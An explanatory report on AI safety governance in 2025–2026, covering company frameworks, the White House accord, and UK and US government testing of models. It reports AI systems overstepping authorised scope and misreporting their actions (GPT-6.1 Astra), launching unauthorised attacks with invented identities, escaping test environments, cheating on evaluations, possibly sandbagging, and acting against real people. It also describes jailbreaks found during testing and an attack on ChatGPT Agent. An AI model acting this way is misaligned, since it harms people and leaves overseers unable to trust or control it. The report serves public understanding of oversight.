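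OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all published frameworks by the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft, and did not publish a final version until August 2025. Mistral AI had published none. The deadline made these differences easy to see, an advantage over the 2023 promises, but a company could meet it with a weak framework, and each company chose its own thresholds.

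The Seoul text was vaguer about individual models, which led to a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. Google said the first release was experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise. Both sides could cite the commitments, which called for transparency but set no date for reporting on each model. But calling a release experimental does not reduce the risk if the public can use the model, and a safety report is most useful before people start using it.

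Companies write their own frameworks, so they can also loosen them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The conditions include announcing the change publicly and judging that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued. The new policy was stricter in some respects, as it added regular public reports on risk.

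Both companies were responding to the problem in the two-developer example, where a developer that tests alone gets the worst result. Promising to be careful only as long as others are is a reasonable response, but it makes each company's safeguards depend on its least careful competitor. It also leaves the company to judge whether that competitor has fallen short, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in deciding that the competitor has.

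### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies do sometimes hold back a model at their own expense. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in ChatGPT and the company's programming tool, Codex, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reason was the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

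Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two of the tests. One checked whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Jain said Astra was also willing to go beyond its original task without checking back for further directions, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The two faults are worse together, because people can correct a model that oversteps if it accurately reports doing so.

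Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the decision to scrap Astra 6.1 came at a bad time for OpenAI, the day before its annual event for software developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way of making the product sound powerful, but thought this was unlikely to be the only motive, since investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

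This is evidence against the view that competition always wins. It is weaker evidence about promises to governments, because Jain judged the model by OpenAI's own standards, and outsiders can't tell how high those are. On the day of the announcement, UK AISI published tests of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI had already released. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. For instance, it invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

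Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks no private company should be making it. He argues that even if OpenAI keeps acting sensibly, Google, Meta and xAI are behind and have strong reasons to rush. OpenAI also plans to build future versions on the same base model, and the public has to trust it to fix the faults first. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. A government could also get that decision wrong, but it would not lose customers by blocking a release.

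### The White House Accord of 2026

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with six companies. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both earlier sets, did not sign the accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the "super intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

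The meeting followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments, and the text reflects this. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
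2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The agreement is one page long, plus a page of signatures.

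The layers are sensible because one can catch what another misses. If each of the first three would miss a given fault one time in four, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in 64. But if the internal team and the auditor both rely on records that the control team chose to keep, one gap in those records could cause all three to miss the fault. The benefit of having several layers therefore depends on how much the auditor can see for itself, which the accord leaves to each company and its auditor to decide.

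The accord improves on the 2023 promises by adding an audit of controls. Companies had already promised to let outsiders test their models, but the audit also covers how a company behaves between releases, including how it runs models in-house. The board committee makes someone senior responsible for acting on bad news, which might have helped with the warnings that OpenAI's executives reportedly disregarded.

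However, none of the four layers involves telling anyone outside the company. The auditors report to the board, and the company does not have to publish their findings or send them to a government. Boeing had a similar arrangement before the 737 MAX crashes, when no rule required employees to report safety problems to the FAA. The accord also lacks a way to monitor compliance, the same fault that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. A researcher scoring the six companies on the accord in 2027 would again depend on what the companies chose to publish.

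*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The accord also sets no deadline and gives nobody the job of enforcing it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The accord's four layers include neither the overseer nor the committee.

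Trump called the accord "morally binding", and The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes him comparing it to a constitution. He justified leaving the work to the companies by saying that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. Developers do know more about their models than governments do, but that could equally be a reason to give outsiders more access. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and Basu thought Sacks was treating the matter as settled.

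Some signatories described the accord more modestly. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" and that how to address AI's risks was still under discussion. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Zuckerberg used almost the same words and added that the accord was not meant to be the only thing the companies would ever do.

Outside experts disagreed about how much self-policing could achieve. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and said companies also need to innovate in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end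 to the race between developers, which he said harms the American people. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what the accord asks.

An auditor could raise p, the chance that somebody notices an unsafe release, but the accord does not increase F, the penalty. A company that breaks its word may still lose customers or embarrass itself in front of the president. OpenAI's caution over Astra suggests that these consequences matter, but they arise only if people outside the company find out.

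The accord's text supports Amodei's reading over Sacks's, since it states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But earlier the same day Trump had promised never to stifle AI's growth, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse over AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was at the White House meeting, told reporters that technical progress had made obsolete the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

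## How do governments test AI models before release?

In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the company examines a model before the public can use it. Government testers report to ministers and security agencies as well as to the company, unlike the auditors promised in the White House accord.

### One test from start to finish

In 2024 the British and American AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the first pre-release tests that governments described in public. The two institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly, and in August the American institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, MeriTalk reports. Anthropic released the new Sonnet on 22 October, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The institutes published their findings on 19 November, four weeks after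 the release.

The US centre later renegotiated both agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes the current versions as memoranda of understanding, which record what both sides intend to do but are usually not legally binding. The current versions cover tests before release, further assessments afterwards and related research.

Testers need access to more than the public product. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which show what someone could get out of a model after stealing it or finding a way around its refusals. Testers also need the normal version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the institutes also had access to internal documents, unreleased tools and details of the defences during their work on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic.

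The US agreements allow some of this testing in classified settings. This matters most for weapons, because a good test of whether a model could help build one has to include some of the right answers. Specialists from several agencies can take part and give feedback through the government taskforce described earlier.

UK AISI's main test areas are cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Testers can measure a model's knowledge quickly by asking it hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. A high score in biology is a warning sign, though it does not show that a novice could use the answers in a laboratory.

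Cyber tests can be more realistic. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. In longer simulations, it has to carry out every step of an attack on a practice network. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by late 2025 models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

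These results depend heavily on how the testers run the test. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists several problems that its staff have found:

- Testers normally limit how much computing power a model may use on a task. When they raise the limit, the model's measured ability changes.
- Models cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read what a model did as well as count its successes.
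- An AI agent running inside the institute's test environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the people operating it, despite measures to prevent this.

A model that knows who is testing it could also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has experimented with ways to detect this. A strong result is more informative than a weak one, because a model that completes an attack without cheating clearly has the ability. A model that fails may lack the ability or may be hiding it, or the testers may have given it too little computing power or the wrong tools. The tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, models under test at UK AISI acted against real people outside the test, and the institute has since tightened its security.

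Time is another constraint. NIST says the access to Sonnet in 2024 lasted for a "limited period". Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts. Testers who make 300 independent attempts have a 74 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 300) of seeing no failure. With 3,000 attempts, that chance falls to 5 percent. After release, thousands of people can keep trying for months, so a short test can easily miss a weakness that the public will find.

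When the testers finish, they send their findings to the developer and to other parts of government. The developer then decides what to fix and, generally, whether to release the model. The British factsheet says test results help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", and a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. However, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that officials had begun to decide who could use the newest models.

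### What the tests have changed

The clearest case of a test changing a product involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI tool that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The US centre got past its security protections by combining ordinary software flaws with a weakness particular to AI agents. The attack worked about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI reports that it fixed them within one business day of being told.

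Both institutes tested Anthropic's safeguards for longer and in more depth, examining several successive versions of the filters it uses to stop people from misusing its models. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling helps them assess particular lines of attack. According to Burges Salmon, the findings led Anthropic to change the filters' design as well as patch individual holes. Testing successive versions can show whether a repair has failed or opened a new hole, which a single test before launch would not.

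Beaumont (2025) reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. These included new "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

These accounts all come from companies and institutes that wanted to show their collaboration working. A company is unlikely to publish a blog post about a weakness it decided not to fix. NIST credits the US agreements with "voluntary product improvements" but gives no number, so the public cannot tell how many of the centre's evaluations led to changes. Repairing a filter also costs much less than delaying a launch. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra rested on its own standards, so it does not show that a government test can stop a release.

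A test can be useful even if the developer changes nothing. UK AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If a government learns that a closed model can carry out a new kind of attack, it may have only a few months to strengthen its defences before that ability is available to everyone. This is partly why UK AISI briefs national security bodies and runs exercises with them.

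### The two institutes compared

Both institutes date from 2023, but they have developed very differently.

| | US testing centre | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Testing completed | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 models by December 2025 |
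| Terms of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Publication | Stopped publishing its research in 2026 | Publishes often |

The two counts of completed tests are not comparable, because an institute can evaluate the same model more than once.

Judging by the American budget, UK AISI spends around $80 million (£60 million) a year. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That increase is about 16 times the US centre's annual allocation. The gap in expertise is somewhat smaller than the gap in money, because the US centre can borrow people from the weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies. But those people have other jobs, and the centre still needs its own staff to build and update tests.

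The UK's AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and now says it has more than 100, including former senior staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It recruited them despite paying less than private companies. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, and institutes in several other countries use it, including the one in the United States.

The institute has kept publishing about individual models. In September 2026 it reported on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations, and on 26 October it published two biology studies. One found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. The other tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will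 achieve less.

Despite its resources, UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could change this. In September 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model to a group of American organisations without letting UK AISI test it first. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026), this was the first time the company had left the institute out, and other developers were still providing access.

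The timing looked bad, because the institute had recently reported that an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos 5, used fake identities during a cyber test. A tester that depends on companies' goodwill may worry that it will lose access to the next model if it publishes an embarrassing report. Anthropic did not explain its decision at the time, but a different explanation soon emerged. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that the rule applied "because they're American companies".

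There is some reason to exclude UK AISI. A model that is good at finding software flaws could find them in American government systems, and officials may want to fix those systems before more people have the model. But UK AISI is one of the few bodies able to tell officials what the model can do, and excluding it left one fewer competent tester looking for problems before release.

UK AISI regained access 17 days after the request became public. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that developers could again share models with the institute without going against the US administration's wishes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that UK AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They suggest that it also develop work that doesn't require early access to models, such as helping private testing firms meet common standards.

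### Who controls the US centre?

The US centre has had less trouble getting access to models. It began under a 2023 executive order by President Biden. Axios reports that it kept testing models under his successor, though many people had expected the new president to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the leading American developers had agreed to government testing within two years of the first agreements.

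The centre's purpose did change. NIST says that the new terms follow directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, and that the agreements should also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The centre has assessed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In July 2026 it worked with UK AISI on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and they found that it was behind the leading American closed models in cyber capability. Comparing countries is a reasonable second task for a government laboratory, but it has little to do with whether an American model is safe.

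The centre has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, and reportedly pushed him out after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. The centre's current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, reflects the president's wish, set out in a September 2026 executive order, to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

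The centre also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials disclosed the request for the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reports.

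Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings. The results could affect the share prices and sales of companies that the president wants to succeed, and officials close to the president might soften or suppress them. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should make policy on such powerful technology. Something similar happened at the FAA, where managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

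Others think the move could help. A small unit deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and a warning about a dangerous model is more likely to lead to action if it reaches people with the power to respond. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions on AI are made. Greater prominence might also bring more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

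There is no public evidence that officials altered a finding, but such evidence would be hard to find because the centre has published no results for outsiders to compare with what the testers originally wrote. The hoped-for increase in funding had not come by November, when the centre's allocation was still $10 million. The move gives its staff more direct access to powerful people, but those people have other interests in the results. Cairncross's office, for example, asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

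Like its US counterpart, UK AISI is close to government. It is part of a ministry, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The two countries differ in what happens to bad news. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that on 29 November the institute wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. Burnham quoted from the letter in Parliament the next day and promised to publish it that afternoon, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Because he wants international action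 on AI, he had reasons to publicise the letter, and a less convenient one might have stayed private.

### Should the results be secret?

Some secrecy is justified. It keeps methods of attack from people who would use them. Published test questions can also end up in the data that companies use to train their next models, which may then score well without having become any safer. Publishing tests based on classified intelligence could reveal what a government knows about its enemies. Developers might also share less information if everything they shared were likely to become public.

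For its first two years, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It did publish some, including those on Sonnet. In December 2025, the Trends Report made two years of results public as trends across many models. Averages like these show how fast AI is improving and reveal little about any one company's defences, but readers can't tell from them which developer did badly.

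When test results are secret, a hospital or bank choosing between two models cannot prefer the one that did better in government tests. Legislators cannot tell whether voluntary testing is working or whether they need to replace it. Independent scientists cannot check the testers' methods for mistakes. Such checks matter because a different limit on computing power can change a test's result. ABC News contrasts AI with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public.

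Rival developers also lose out when a government testing centre publishes nothing, because in a Stag Hunt each needs reassurance that the others are testing, and without it each has to guess. A centre that has examined models from five competing companies could provide that reassurance without revealing anyone's secrets by confirming which models it tested, for how long and with what access.

Most of the good reasons for secrecy apply to methods and unrepaired flaws, and they do not justify a centre hiding its conclusions indefinitely. OpenAI described the weakness in ChatGPT Agent after fixing it. In 2024 the two institutes published an overview of their findings on Sonnet and a more detailed technical report within a month of the model's release. The US centre was in the same department and relied on the same kind of voluntary agreement then as it does now, so neither the department nor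 the agreement can explain why it later stopped publishing.

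## Is the US government's review of new models still voluntary?

Review is still legally voluntary. No federal law requires a developer to show the government a new model before releasing it, and the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 creates no such duty. But ten days later the administration forced Anthropic's two strongest models off the market, and OpenAI then limited a release at officials' request. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over an earlier refusal, so every developer had some idea of what could happen if it refused.

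### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding on each strike. These limits existed only in the contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use.

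In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

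He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the justification for it, emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

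Hegseth relied on two statutes. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" them. Congress wrote it because lawmakers worried in 2010 that global supply chains exposed military networks to attack. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 9 March Anthropic went to a federal court in California to challenge the use of section 3252, and to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to challenge the use of the 2018 act.

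The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the measures within three weeks, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the department has installed it. The government then argued that a future version might arrive already sabotaged, although the department and its cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused section 3252. Her ruling left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

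The appeals judges in Washington deferred more to the government. In April they declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the act or the Constitution, because balancing the risks of new technology was part of his job.

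The two courts applied different statutes, but both considered whether the government had violated the Constitution, and their rulings on that question are hard to reconcile. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

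The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that an army cannot easily rely on a tool if the supplier reserves the right to decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that such a supplier creates for military operations. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to bar a defence contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

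The dispute was about how the government could use a model, not whether one was safe to release to the public. But it affected later negotiations over releases because it showed how much the executive branch could harm a developer before any court reached a final decision. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

### Mythos and the abandoned order

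On 7 April, while that litigation was under way, Anthropic announced that it would give selected organisations a new model, Mythos, to find and fix flaws in important software. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand. On 17 April, Amodei met White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began using the model around then, even though the president had told every agency to drop Anthropic's products.

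A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and interest in checking such models before release grew quickly. Kevin Hassett, the director of the president's National Economic Council, suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug", which needs the agency's approval. Trump was due to sign an order on reviews on 21 May but withdrew it hours before the ceremony. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Just Security, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to concern that the order could slow American companies in their race with China. Review was voluntary in both the withdrawn draft and the version Trump signed on 2 June. The signed version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause saying that the order does not create a licensing system.

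### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order's title is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section on new models sets up a process with several steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
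2. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model is above that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development.
3. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

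Cyber capability is the order's only criterion, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the process. The order leaves the threshold to the agencies, and because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know whether its model meets it until it asks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a narrow definition, a short review or a developer's refusal to take part could each leave dangerous models unexamined. The order provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the work, including a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, from existing budgets.

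The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though many people describe them as a review before public release. A developer that wanted its partners to have a model on 1 September would give the government access by 2 August. If the public release came six weeks after the partners' release, it would fall on 13 October, 72 days after the government got access. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have a model before the public does. It also doesn't define a trusted partner, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that a developer and the government could agree never to release a model more widely.

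Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section on new models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from citing that section as a source of such a power, but it does not stop them from using other laws. Section 5 expressly leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact. An administration could therefore comply with the order and still block a release under a different law.

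### The June export controls

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

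The official explanation came mostly through the press. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays what officials told Axios. The government apparently feared that a jailbreak would let unauthorised people use Fable's cyber capabilities. The report of the jailbreak seems to have come from Amazon. One official said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems.

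If officials believed that a public model could break into government systems, asking for a few weeks to repair them was sensible. But they published neither the order nor the evidence, so outsiders can't judge how serious the jailbreak was. It is also unclear why Anthropic was the right target if other companies' models had similar abilities. The Pentagon dispute makes this harder to assess. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is highly critical, but concedes that the restriction may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

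Export controls were an odd legal tool to use, since they exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners. The Commerce Department usually imposes them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so a rule about foreigners could apply in Anthropic's offices in California. Transformer argues that officials knew Anthropic would have to withdraw the models entirely, and used the controls to get a result they could not order directly under any AI law. This is an inference about their motives, but the official's remark about asking Anthropic to pause the release supports it.

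The department lifted the restriction on 1 July, after 19 days.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing its next model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic's models were offline. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this limit. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

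The government saw OpenAI's model first, selected users got it next, and the public got it at least 12 days later. This closely followed the process in the executive order, although the agencies' deadline for designing that process was still more than a month away. The government did not order OpenAI to do this, and the company could have refused. Nobody has published evidence that officials threatened the company.

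A request can still carry an unstated threat. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen a rival decline a similar request and lose its two best products. The administration had shown that it could impose a large penalty (F in the earlier discussion of two competing developers) without a new law. American nuclear operators face a similar threat, but they know which standards they have to meet. A developer that doesn't know the standard may decide that the safest course is to please officials, even if that doesn't make its model safe.

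### A framework nobody outside has read

The order gave the agencies until 1 August to agree a voluntary framework with developers. The White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

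The framework leaves out open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework depends on voluntary cooperation from developers, which the government can't expect from Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, said it "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Open models have been matching the cyber abilities of closed ones within months, so any American review can only give defenders some extra time.

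The framework's secrecy affects developers unequally. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only large companies have read the framework and that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A large company can time its training runs and launches around the government's schedule, but a small one may not know whether its model is covered. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published.

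There are good reasons to keep the threshold and the test questions classified, but the government could publish how long officials have, who makes the final decision, and how a developer can object without revealing anything about how to attack a computer. The lack of published rules has also left allies unsure how the framework affects them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The question has some urgency because the White House asked developers in September to keep new models from British testers.

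### The case for and against government approval

The administration says it has not created a licensing system. It designed the framework with developers, who can choose whether to take part, and a White House official has denied that the White House approves releases. The record partly supports this, since the government never banned a model permanently and both Anthropic and OpenAI had their models on general release within weeks. Officials can also argue that Congress had passed no law for a model like Mythos, and that the alternative was to leave government networks exposed while lawmakers debated. But by the official's own account of 12 June, a company declined a request to pause and the government then ordered it to stop, which gives other companies good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

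That pattern is why some critics call the result de facto licensing. Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare article on open questions and the Center for American Progress article, thinks the steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. He worries mainly that, with no published rules, a president could abuse the system, for example by naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other, or by delaying a model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened, but a well-designed system would let outsiders confirm that neither had.

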